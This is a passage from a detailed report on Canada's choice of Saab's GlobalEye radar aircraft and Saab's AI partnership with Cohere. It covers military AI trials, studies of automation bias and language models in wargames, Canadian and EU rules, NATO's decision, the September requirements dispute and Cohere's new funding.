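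Neither the announcement nor Naval Today's *Canadian Navy turns to agentic AI for ship support* (2026) gives a price, schedule or measure of success. By early December 2026, neither company appeared to have published results. Thales's British AI unit has progressed further with a different system. In July, its partnership with the Royal Air Force's digital branch reported the unit's first operational deployment, according to Military Embedded Systems' *AI-enabled mission support system deploys for U.K. defense ministry*.

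If the navy project works, it will be the best available evidence that a GlobalEye maintenance tool could work. The developer is the same, the user would again be the Canadian military, and the software must also run without an outside connection. But Thales already maintains the ships, which should give it access to their repair records. Canada has no GlobalEyes, so it has no repair records for them. The navy could make the comparison much more useful by publishing how long its staff spend on paperwork and how long ships wait for parts, before and after the software is introduced.

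### An AI agent in a Gripen

Saab has already put another company's AI into one of its aircraft. In May and June 2025, it tested Centaur, an air combat agent from the German defence company Helsing, in a Gripen E fighter. Helsing (2025) says that Sweden's defence procurement agency contracted the work and that the flights took place over the Baltic Sea with a safety pilot available.

The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) describes three test flights. In the last, on 3 June, Centaur faced a Gripen D with a human pilot. The starting distances, speeds and angles varied between runs, and the missiles were simulated. A radar aircraft gave both aircraft targeting data and direction. In some runs, the testers cut off the command-and-control data to see how Centaur would manage without it.

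Saab (2025) says Centaur controlled the Gripen E, flying complex manoeuvres and cueing the pilot to fire. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first* instead reports that the first two tests used a simulator and that a pilot followed Centaur's commands in the third, which would make Centaur an adviser to the pilot. Saab and Helsing ran the tests and should know what happened, but they also benefit from the more impressive account.

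Neither company announced how many engagements Centaur won, so outsiders can't tell how close the contest was. Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer and a test pilot, said it was "not a given" that a human would beat an opponent with AI support.

Centaur learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. Training adjusts the agent to make its expected total reward as large as possible:

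J = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Each r is the reward at one moment, E means the average over many simulated fights, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A simple scheme might give 1 for shooting down the opponent and −1 for being shot down. Helsing used self-play, in which the agent fights copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* (2025) reports more than 500,000 simulated flight hours, equal to about 57 years of continuous flight.

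A language model is first trained differently, to predict the next token in a text. It estimates the probability p of each possible token, and training reduces its error, −ln p, on the token that actually follows. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.25, the error is 1.39; at 0.5 it is 0.69. Developers often then use reinforcement learning as well, which requires some way to score the answers. A simulator can determine who won a dogfight, but scoring a summary of an air picture is harder because someone has to decide which details mattered.

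Centaur's success is therefore weak evidence of how well Cohere's models would work on GlobalEye, but better evidence of Saab's ability to install outside software. Preparatory testing began only six months before the flights, and the Gripen E's open design made major modifications unnecessary. Saab also had a paying government customer for Centaur, but has announced none for its work with Cohere.

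### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI with air battle managers, whose work closely resembles that of a GlobalEye crew. They also help match weapons to targets, and some fly on the E-3. Since April 2025 the service has held two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions. In most of the experiments, companies and military programmers write tools for one of these decisions, and battle managers try the tools in simulated combat.

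The first DASH brought together US and Canadian personnel. According to ExecutiveGov, battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new tools. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) reports a dramatic cut in decision time but gives no figures. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, since the crews used the tools only in the second scenario. Having half the crews start with AI would have helped separate the effect of practice from that of the tools.

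In DASH 2, in July 2025, six companies and one military team built tools to choose the best available weapon for a target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says that the tools responded in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with similar accuracy.

Other officials gave different figures. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force recalls that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. That makes the software about 120 times as fast. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, cited a sixteen-fold gain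 in speed, which would cut 16 minutes to one. The officials may have measured different things, such as how long the software ran and how long a person took to decide with its help, which matters more to a crew.

More options aren't always helpful. In the experiment, two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. About 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, though Ohlund said a single correction would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, a list of 300 would contain 90 bad options. Nobody could check all 300 in a fast-moving fight, so the software's ranking would largely determine which ones a person considered.

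Claude said the options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The tools missed details, he said, such as cloudy weather when choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. He took this partly as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better.

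DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The task was to plan a sequence of moves that might combine aircraft, refuelling, jamming and satellites. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

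This comparison favours the software in several ways. It sets the best tool against typical human performance, and the Air Force didn't publish the other tools' scores. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The people and the computers all received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but only the people forgot some of the material. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted all the spreadsheets and converted the written material so that its software could use it.

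The experiment was also a weak test of the weather problem Claude had described. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so staff introduced events such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (false statements invented by a language model), but he remained concerned about models not trained on military jargon. He also said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

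First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who served in an airborne air control squadron, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions". She was sceptical at first but came to value them as a starting point. Her account suggests a more realistic use than the 97% figure does, in which an experienced person corrects the AI's quick draft.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools in one experiment, called MASH. One identified objects of interest, another matched them with weapons or other resources, and a third produced plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia as saying his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six. Ohlund's staff were still analysing the data. Linking the tools creates a new risk because if the first tool misidentifies an airliner, the others may produce a sound plan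 against the wrong aircraft.

| Experiment | Task | People alone | With AI | Quality of the AI's options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon for a target | About 16 minutes, three options | About eight seconds, ten options | Error rate similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a course of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under one minute | 97% viable for the best tool |
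| MASH, May 2026 | Identify, match and plan | 50–60 minutes per task | Five or six tasks in that time, by one captain's account | No figures published |

The times for DASH 2 are Claude's. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes another DASH in July 2026 that again compared runs with and without the companies' tools, but the article gives no speeds or error rates.

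A human-performance unit of the Air Force Research Laboratory collected the data in DASH 2 and was a partner in DASH 3. The unit has relevant expertise but belongs to the service that is promoting the programme. The Air Force's articles don't include the number of trials or how much the results varied, so outsiders can't judge how much of the results was due to chance.

For GlobalEye, the experiments are most relevant to planning and directing an operation. They show that software can quickly produce options that trained battle managers find useful. They offer less evidence about whether it can help identify an unknown aircraft, which is a basic task on patrol. The tests also took place in an office with unclassified data, so the tools didn't have to work with a live radar, an aircraft's limited computers or an unreliable link to the ground.

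### Language models in simulated crises

The Air Force hasn't disclosed how many of the DASH tools used language models. Researchers have tested such models in simulated crises, and the results were less encouraging.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, repeatedly asked five models the same questions in a wargame and measured how much their advice differed in meaning. All five were inconsistent, and some of the recommendations had little or nothing in common. For most of the models, rewording a question without changing its meaning could alter the answer more than the random choice of tokens did.

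*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

Neither study included a Cohere model, and developers have since replaced all the models tested with much stronger ones. The scenarios also concerned government decisions, while a GlobalEye crew would more often ask for a list of tracks or a draft report. But an air force could easily use the same methods before accepting a model. It could ask the same question in 20 wordings, or change only the nationality of an aircraft, and check whether the answer changed when it shouldn't.

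### Automation bias

Thales, Cohere and the US Air Force all promise that a person will remain in control. The protection this gives depends on whether the person notices the software's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, or to overlook a problem because the machine hasn't reported it.

For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, although they knew the gauges were reliable.

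If an AI tool misidentifies five of every 100 aircraft, an operator who catches 90% of those mistakes misses 0.5 of them on average. An operator who catches only 35%, as the students did with wrong instructions, misses 3.25. That is more than six times as many, though both operators could truthfully report that a human had checked every identification.

Professional crews are better trained than students, but they can also act on a wrong automated classification. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile, and the Tornado's IFF was not working. The British inquiry found several causes and noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system. A radar aircraft's crew could face the same combination of a missing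 IFF reply, a classification that appears certain and little time to decide.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators overconfident in AI. However, the participants were members of the public, and air force crews may behave differently.

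Too little trust is also a problem. The War Zone describes an earlier American trial in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant because he thought it would endanger him. Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort alone is a poor goal, because a comfortable crew may accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

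The organisers of a GlobalEye trial could insert some wrong suggestions into a simulated patrol and record how often operators accepted them and how often they rejected correct ones. They would also have to run the test late in a long shift, when tired operators are more likely to let the software decide. The published DASH results include no such measurements.

### Canadian and European rules

Canada's 2017 defence policy, *Strong, Secure, Engaged*, commits the armed forces to "appropriate human involvement" in using military capabilities that can exert lethal force, but doesn't define "appropriate". National Defence's 2024 AI strategy aims for an "AI-enabled" organisation by 2030 and makes ethics, safety and trust one of its five areas of work. Both are policies that a government can change without passing a law.

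Canada has also endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration, which isn't legally binding, calls on states to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Canada's civilian directive on automated decisions requires departments to assess a system's effects before using it, but it covers administrative decisions and exempts national security systems.

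The binding rules come mainly from the law of armed conflict. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to which Canada is a party, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They can't pass this duty to software. The protocol also requires states to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". This clearly covers missiles, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers software that only informs a decision, so a state might buy such software without a weapons review.

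The European Union's AI Act (2024) would add few requirements for GlobalEye. It excludes AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the act's preamble, this is because national security remains the responsibility of member states and international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. Sweden and France could therefore use Cohere's software on their GlobalEyes without meeting the act's requirements for high-risk systems. The exclusion depends on how the software is used, so if an air force lent it to the police or used it for civilian border control, the act could apply to that work.

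### When a summary shapes a decision

Companies often present language models as aids that find and summarise information, and Cohere's usage policy treats document summaries as back-office work. One view is that such tools do not affect the decision to use force, because a commander still makes it and answers for it. Commanders have always relied on staff officers to condense reports, and those officers also forget things and make mistakes. Conventional radar software already filters out most of what the antenna receives. A model that reads every report may also alert a commander to something a tired officer would have missed.

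Critics reply that whoever selects the information can influence a decision that someone else makes. For example, a GlobalEye operator might ask a model for a summary and read that an unidentified aircraft is flying toward the coast and not answering IFF queries. If the model left out that the aircraft was broadcasting as an airliner until two minutes earlier, every statement in the summary would still be true. But the operator would be more likely to send a fighter, and its pilot would start with the same false impression.

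Ohlund compares the DASH software to a staff officer who packages options for a general, and wants it to offer commanders "the highest quality menu of decisions". Commanders can reject every option, but under time pressure they are unlikely to think of one that the software omitted.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants and that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military replied that the system was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the magazine's account is right, human approval had become little more than a formality. The military's description of the software could still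 be accurate, because a database can shape a decision when people rely on it without checking further.

GlobalEye's crew would usually be identifying aircraft and ships, and most encounters would end without force, but the same mechanism would still apply when a crew reported a threat. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that military AI should support human judgement without replacing it. On a radar aircraft, that would mean giving the operator the underlying tracks and enough time to examine them, and keeping a record of what the model displayed and left out. After a mistake, investigators could then determine whether the operator had ignored good information or never received it.

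## Canada's choice of GlobalEye, May to December 2026

On 27 May 2026, nine weeks after Saab and Cohere announced their MOU, Canada named Saab its preferred supplier of AEW&C aircraft. This opened negotiations, but Canada had not bought anything. Carney announced the choice with Sweden's prime minister at CANSEC, a defence trade show in Ottawa. They did not disclose the number of aircraft or a contract date, according to Jennings (2026) in *Canada selects GlobalEye for future AEW&C requirement*.

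Carney told the trade show that Canada had "entered into negotiations to procure" the aircraft. In a news release, the Government of Canada (2026) more cautiously described "discussions" that would help it assess Saab's proposal but did not commit it to a purchase.

### The official reasons

The release gave broad military reasons: a radar aircraft would detect and track threats at long range, including in the Arctic, and strengthen Canada's contribution to NORAD. Stephen Fuhr, the secretary of state for defence procurement, called GlobalEye "a proven solution". At the time, the United Arab Emirates was the only country flying it, with five in service.

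The economic reasons were more specific. Bombardier already builds the business jet in Canada, and the government expected Saab to transfer technology and do the work of converting the jet into a surveillance aircraft there. In the published speech, Carney added engineering, research and possibly some production of radar components to the expected work. He also said the jet's content was 20% American. That share would appeal to a government trying to rely less on American suppliers, although a single American part could still delay an aircraft if its export needed US government approval.

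Carney's office projected that the purchase would "support 3,000 jobs" in Canadian aerospace and defence, a figure that may include existing jobs. Saab had earlier forecast 3,600 jobs from building GlobalEye in Canada. Carney's office didn't explain how it arrived at the lower figure.

On the same day, Carney put the revised industrial benefits policy into effect. It sets a new 90-day standard for approving companies' proposed deals. If Saab signed a paid contract with Cohere, Saab could therefore find out fairly quickly whether the spending would count toward its obligations.

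### Where the figure of 40 aircraft comes from

Canada wants six GlobalEyes. In the same announcement, the Prime Minister promised that Canadians would build no less than one-third of the projected GlobalEye fleet over the next 15 years, which meant "at least 40 aircraft, including orders from Allies".

Some reports confused the two numbers. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Canada signerer avtale om kjøp av svenske overvåkingfly*, a Norwegian news item from September, correctly states that Canada plans to buy six aircraft but describes the May talks as covering at least 40. Defense News (2026) had explained in May that the 40 were a share of the orders expected from various allies.

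The forecast is ambitious. If 40 aircraft are one-third of the fleet, the whole fleet is about 120, or eight a year for 15 years. By October Saab had firm orders for 12. NATO's ten, Canada's six, the Netherlands' one and France's option on two more would bring the total to 31. Nearly three-quarters of the projected fleet would still have to come from orders that nobody had publicly discussed. Saab's chief executive, Micael Johansson, wants to build six aircraft a year by around 2030, but even at that rate Saab would finish only 90 in 15 years. A Canadian production line might make up the difference.

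If sales fall short, one-third of the aircraft sold would be fewer than 40. With 60 sold, for example, one-third would be 20, and Canada would get half the work that the figure of 40 suggests.

Every new GlobalEye starts as a jet from the Toronto area, so in a loose sense Canadians already help build all of them. The promise adds something only if "built" refers to converting the jets, which Saab now does in Sweden. Carney's speech listed conversion among the planned Canadian work.

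Johansson was less precise than Carney, telling CTV News, "It's a big pipeline, a portion of that pipeline will be built here." Army Recognition reported that Saab had committed to Canadian participation in assembly, mission integration, software support and upgrades, among other things. Cohere would fit most easily into software support and upgrades. But in May no contract bound Saab to any of this, and industrial participation was still a subject for negotiation in September.

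One Canadian partner, CAE, got a more definite role. Shephard Media's *North American appetite for European AEW&C aircraft bolstered as Canada picks GlobalEye* reports that CAE and Saab signed their teaming agreement on the day of Carney's announcement. CAE was also L3Harris's training partner, so it had a good chance of work whichever company won. Its simulators will have to reproduce GlobalEye's operator consoles closely. If Saab later adds an AI tool to those consoles, CAE will have to add it to the simulators too, so that crews can practise with it and learn to spot its mistakes.

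### NATO's decision

Six weeks later, at a summit in Ankara on 7 July, eleven allies announced that they would buy GlobalEye together as the alliance's new AWACS, according to NATO (2026). Janes lists them as Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Germany, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Romania and Sweden. NATO had not placed an order, but Saab said that formal negotiations would now begin on up to ten aircraft.

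The Saab planes would replace NATO's fourteen E-3s, which have an average age of 44 years. NATO had chosen Boeing's E-7 to replace them in 2023 but dropped the plan in late 2025, after Washington sought to scale back its own E-7 programme, according to the aviation news service ch-aviation. Reuters put the cost of the new plan at roughly US$4.5 billion (Siebold, in *NATO picks Swedish Saab early-warning planes over US rival*).

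650 CKOM's *NATO looks to Saab to build up to 10 surveillance planes* (2026) distinguishes the NATO fleet from the six aircraft for Canada's own air force. Canada has a part in both projects. Sweden's air force chief told Janes that he wanted to contribute crew members to the NATO fleet, which would have a multinational force. The countries still had to sign a memorandum of understanding to set it up.

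The decision helped Carney's case, because Canada would fly the same type of aircraft as many of its European allies. It did less to settle doubts about NORAD, since the United States, Canada's only partner there, was not among the eleven.

### What a larger fleet would mean for shared software

Saab had said in March that its work with Cohere would also serve GlobalEye operators outside Canada. NATO's decision made that prospect more valuable, because much of the cost of software is in developing and testing it, which is done once. To use an invented figure, if a maintenance tool cost C$32 million to develop, that would be about C$5.3 million per aircraft across Canada's six, or C$2 million per aircraft across sixteen.

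A larger fleet would also produce more data. Suppose each aircraft flies 800 hours a year and a certain radar part fails once every 5,000 hours. Six aircraft would have about one such failure a year, and sixteen would have between two and three. If a statistical model needed 20 examples to learn the warning signs, six aircraft would take about 21 years to supply them and sixteen would take about eight. With a search tool, each additional repair record could help a technician elsewhere who faces the same fault.

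These savings depend on the aircraft being alike. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence says NATO's aircraft will carry the "Initial Alliance Future Surveillance and Control capability", named after the alliance's programme to replace AWACS. If NATO and Canada choose different equipment, their manuals, fault codes and track databases will differ. Labels on each document would let a search tool handle these differences, but software connected to the mission system would need separate testing for each version.

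The operators would also have to agree to share their records. Fault reports can reveal how often an air force flies and how many of its aircraft are out of action. The operators could compromise by pooling records of ordinary parts, such as pumps and generators, while each country keeps its radar and mission data to itself.

If Cohere released a better model, Canada might want it immediately while NATO was still testing it, and Saab would have to support both versions. NATO would also be free to choose another AI supplier or none.

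### The September dispute

On 9 September CBC reported that GlobalEye did not meet all of the Royal Canadian Air Force's requirements. CBC's sources were unnamed air force officers and industry representatives, according to *The RCAF’s war on Saab’s GlobalEye continues*, an article in Esprit de Corps, a Canadian military magazine that strongly favours the purchase. The sources said a recent military assessment had concluded that the aircraft would need modifications before it was ready for operations.

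Accounts differ on how far the aircraft fell short of the requirements. Esprit de Corps reports that it met only "a portion" of them. Evertiq's *Saabs GlobalEye uppges inte uppfylla alla kanadensiska krav* (2026), a Swedish report that draws on CBC and The Defence Post, uses a word that suggests a small fraction. Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate without the assessment. Evertiq gives the fullest list of reported shortcomings.

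| Reported shortcoming | Why it matters | Reply or possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The main radar covers about 300 degrees, not 360 | The crew has weaker coverage ahead and behind | Saab says it can add radars in the nose and tail |
| No air-to-air refuelling | Flights can last only as long as the fuel on board | Saab says it can add this if Canada requires it |
| Too few crew positions | Fewer people can identify aircraft and direct fighters | Changes to the cabin, or operators on the ground |
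| Communications equipment doesn't meet NORAD's needs | The aircraft can't take full part in NORAD operations | Different radios and data links |
| Objections to the radar's range and frequency | Both affect which objects the radar can detect, and how far away | Evertiq reports none |

The gap in radar coverage consists of two sectors of about 30 degrees each, which are about 157 km wide at a distance of 300 km. A crew can partly make up for this by turning, since a turn of just over 15 degrees brings an object straight ahead into the well-covered area. But the turn also moves the weak sectors elsewhere, and a crew that has to keep turning can't always fly the best patrol route.

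Refuelling matters because of Canada's size. At 900 km/h, a GlobalEye patrolling an area 2,700 km from its base, roughly the distance from Winnipeg to Resolute in the high Arctic, would spend three hours flying each way. If it can stay up for 12 hours, it has six hours on patrol, so constant coverage takes four flights a day. If a tanker extended each flight to 18 hours, two flights would be enough, although the crew would need somewhere to rest. Using airfields farther north would shorten the trip.

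The objection to the radar's frequency is harder to assess because Evertiq doesn't explain it. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the length of the antenna. With an 8 m antenna, Erieye's 10 cm wavelength gives a beam nearly 4 km wide 300 km away. A lower frequency, with a wavelength of 25 cm, would widen the beam to about 9 km, making it harder to separate two aircraft flying close together, but longer waves can return stronger echoes from some stealthy aircraft.

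Most of the remedies would take up space, add weight or use electrical power on a business jet, as would a computer for Cohere's models. If Canada asks for two more radars and more operator consoles, Saab may have little room left for an AI server in the cabin. But a shortage of crew positions could make AI more attractive, because it might relieve operators of routine work such as logging and reporting, though it would not replace a person who talks to fighter pilots.

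### Choosing before the requirements were ready

CBC also reported that the air force had neither finished its detailed requirements nor sent them to potential suppliers when the government chose Saab. Alan Williams, a former head of purchasing at National Defence, told CBC that the government didn't need such odd detours to speed up the purchase. He said they undermined the process and made Canada look very amateurish.

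Opposition politicians had been asking about this since June. In *Q-1333*, a written question, Conservative member of parliament Tochor (2026) asked when the government had received the air force's requirements, when the minister had decided against a competition, and when officials and ministers had discussed the requirements with the air force. The government had until 21 September to answer.

The Conservatives then wrote to the auditor general, who examines government spending, and the parliamentary budget officer, who analyses costs for parliament. They asked both to investigate whether the government had followed all proper procedures, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *Ottawa takes next step in negotiations on possible GlobalEye purchase from Saab* (2026).

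DIA spokesperson Sofiya Sapeha responded to the CBC report by saying that the agency knew what the military wanted and what GlobalEye could do. She said the government had found that no available aircraft provided everything on the list and that GlobalEye was the best choice for Canada. Fuhr, a former fighter pilot, said the government sometimes had to accept an "85 per cent solution" and weigh the requirements against other considerations. The government also cited cost, jobs, industrial development and geopolitics in defending its decision.

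Sapeha's point is plausible, since each of the three aircraft had weaknesses. But she didn't say which requirements the E-7 and Aeris X failed to meet, or how important each one was. Fuhr's 85% was probably a figure of speech. Even an exact percentage would be of limited use, because an aircraft could meet 17 of 20 requirements and still be unsuitable if one of the other three was essential.

Philippe Lagasse, a Canadian defence scholar, had raised similar doubts about the choice. He mentioned a rumour that the E-7 met the military's requirements better, notably because it can refuel in the air, a capability still in development for the Bombardier jet. The E-7 would also have made it easier to work with American, Australian and British forces, and it shares an airframe with the P-8A patrol aircraft that Canada has bought. But he thought Saab's offer clearly suited Carney's plans to diversify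 Canada's suppliers and build up its defence industry.

Supporters stress speed and independence from the United States. Esprit de Corps argues that Canada will get its aircraft much sooner than through a long competition, and gain jobs during a trade war. The magazine attributes the criticism to officers who want closer ties with the American military, though such officers could still be right about the radar. It also says the air force's leaders reportedly didn't know the deal was coming. Much of its account relies on anonymous sources, as did CBC's reporting on the shortcomings.

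Richard Shimooka, an analyst at the Macdonald-Laurier Institute in Ottawa, went further, claiming that GlobalEye can't integrate with American systems. The reported assessment is more limited and describes communications equipment that Canada would need to adapt. NATO's plans also weaken his claim, because its new radar aircraft will have to work with American forces in Europe. Still, NORAD may have requirements of its own, and some of the secure equipment would probably need American approval.

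National Defence's original timetable put detailed work on the project years away, so a government that wanted the aircraft sooner had good reason not to wait. But it could have asked the air force to finish its requirements first and still negotiated with a single company. The government weakened its bargaining position on the price of the modifications by naming Saab before settling them, although it could still threaten to walk away.

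### The term sheet and the purchase since September

On 25 September, sixteen days after the CBC report, Saab announced its non-binding term sheet with the DIA for six GlobalEyes, plus training and support. The two sides are to negotiate a configuration that reflects Canada's operational requirements, as well as industrial participation, development of the aircraft's capabilities and management of the programme.

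The reported shortcomings would all fall under the first of these subjects, so the term sheet does not resolve them. Johansson said Saab was well placed to "demonstrate" how its aircraft could meet Canada's needs. Canada had also not finished reviewing its F-35 order. Noovo Info's *Avions de surveillance* (2026) notes that the review should have ended a year earlier.

By early December, Canada and Saab did not appear to have announced a contract, a price or delivery dates. Under NATO's plan, ten aircraft would cost US$4.5 billion, or US$450 million each. At that price, six would cost US$2.7 billion, or about C$3.7 billion. This is only a rough guide to Canada's cost because NATO's total may include different equipment and services, and Canada's modifications would cost extra. The Canadian government's earlier estimate of more than C$5 billion also covers upkeep and buildings.

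Canada's delivery dates depend partly on Saab's other customers. Johansson said NATO could receive its first aircraft in 2030 if the parties agreed soon. Saab still has to deliver seven aircraft on order, and NATO and the Netherlands may want eleven more. At six a year, those 18 would take three years to build. Canada could negotiate earlier delivery. A second conversion line in Canada might eventually speed up production, but Saab would first have to set it up and train its workers.

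Neither the auditor general nor the parliamentary budget officer appeared to have announced an inquiry into the purchase. The auditor general published a set of reports on 29 October. *Poor oversight and vague outlines* (Smith, 2026), a parliamentary journalist's summary, lists none on GlobalEye and describes the defence report as covering the military's management of ammunition. A full audit usually takes many months, so one requested in September was very unlikely to have been ready by 29 October.

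The DIA's chief executive, Doug Guzman, may also be leaving. After reports that he would step down after about a year, frustrated by slow bureaucracy, two Conservative defence critics, Bezan and Kibble, wrote to Carney about delays in defence purchasing generally. Their letter didn't mention GlobalEye, but the agency leads the talks with Saab, and a change of chief executive could slow them.

### Cohere in the official documents

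Canada's main announcements of the selection and Saab's announcement of the term sheet don't mention Cohere as a partner or describe any AI work on GlobalEye.

| Document | Mention of Cohere | Mention of AI | Closest reference to such work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government news release, 27 May | None | None | "technology integration" |
| Prime minister's news release, 27 May | None | None | Jobs in "engineering and compute" |
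| Carney's speech, 27 May | Only in the name of the venue | Yes, but not in connection with GlobalEye | Research and development |
| Saab's term sheet announcement, 25 September | None | None | "capability development" |

Carney gave his speech in the newly renamed Cohere Centre, and called the name a sign of how closely technology and defence had become linked. He also said that protecting Canada's sovereignty required "unimpeded access to artificial intelligence". He did not mention Cohere's agreement with Saab when he listed Canadian work on the aircraft.

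The term sheet doesn't appear to be public, and it could contain details that Saab left out of its announcement. "Capability development" might include AI, but it could just as well refer to the extra radars and air-to-air refuelling that the air force reportedly wants.

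## Cohere's new owners and the question of sovereignty

On 29 October 2026, about five weeks after Saab announced its term sheet with Canada, Prime Minister Mark Carney committed the government to buying a stake in Cohere for up to C$1.6 billion. By then, Cohere was also completing a merger with a German company. Both changes affect whether Cohere's software can give a Canadian military aircraft the independence that the word "sovereign" suggests.

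### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha is a language model developer from Heidelberg that sells mainly to German companies and public authorities. In April, a month after its MOU with Saab, Cohere announced that it would merge with Aleph Alpha. On 16 September Cohere said the two companies had signed a definitive agreement, subject to final approval by regulators. At the end of October, BetaKit's *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026) described the acquisition as in its final steps. Neither company appeared to have announced the deal's completion by early December.

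The combined company will keep the name Cohere and employ more than 1,000 people. It plans to have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and to keep the Heidelberg office as a research centre. Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, will become chief operating officer when the deal closes.

In April Cohere said the merged company would be "anchored in" Germany and Canada, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere* (2026). In October Carney said the company would stay Canadian. A company with two headquarters can make both promises, but they may be hard to keep if the German and Canadian governments want different things from it.

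The merger could help Cohere's work with Saab. Germany and eight other EU countries belong to the group that plans to buy GlobalEyes for NATO, and some of them may prefer a supplier with engineers in Europe.

### A round of up to C$7 billion

The federal money is part of Cohere's Series E funding round. Cohere (2026) announced the round's "initial close" on 29 October, meaning a first group of investors had completed their agreements. It is seeking up to C$7 billion. The lead investor is Germany's Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl and had earlier committed US$600 million, as Dina (2026) reports in *‘Frontier fatalism’*. Bell Ventures, Bullhound Capital and the Canadian government are new investors, while Nvidia, Inovia Capital and Prosperity7 Ventures had invested before.

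Cohere declined to say how much of the C$7 billion investors had committed. Its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it". Taken literally, that means more than C$3.5 billion.

It is also unclear how much Canada has paid. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) treats the purchase as done, but the government called the investment "planned" on the day of the announcement and will pay in stages.

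The published figures allow a rough estimate of Canada's share. Bloomberg valued Cohere at US$20.5 billion before the new money. Adding a full round of US$5 billion gives US$25.5 billion, or C$35.7 billion at an exchange rate of 1.40, which matches the valuation Cohere announced. If Canada pays the full C$1.6 billion, it will own about 4.5% of the company (1.6 ÷ 35.7). The share would be slightly larger if the round fell short of its target, and smaller if Cohere issued more shares to Aleph Alpha's owners.

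The federal commitment of C$1.6 billion, or about US$1.14 billion, is easy to confuse with the roughly US$1.5 billion to US$1.6 billion that Cohere had already raised from all its investors. Fundbat's *Cohere*, an unsigned online tracker, lists six investments between 2021 and September 2025 that total US$1.535 billion. Canada may therefore put in about three-quarters as much as all investors combined had by September 2025.

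Some of that earlier money also had federal links. The federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada was one of two investors that together committed US$100 million in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). The Public Sector Pension Investment Board, another existing shareholder, manages pension money for federal employees and the armed forces. Both invest at arm's length from ministers.

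### The conditions

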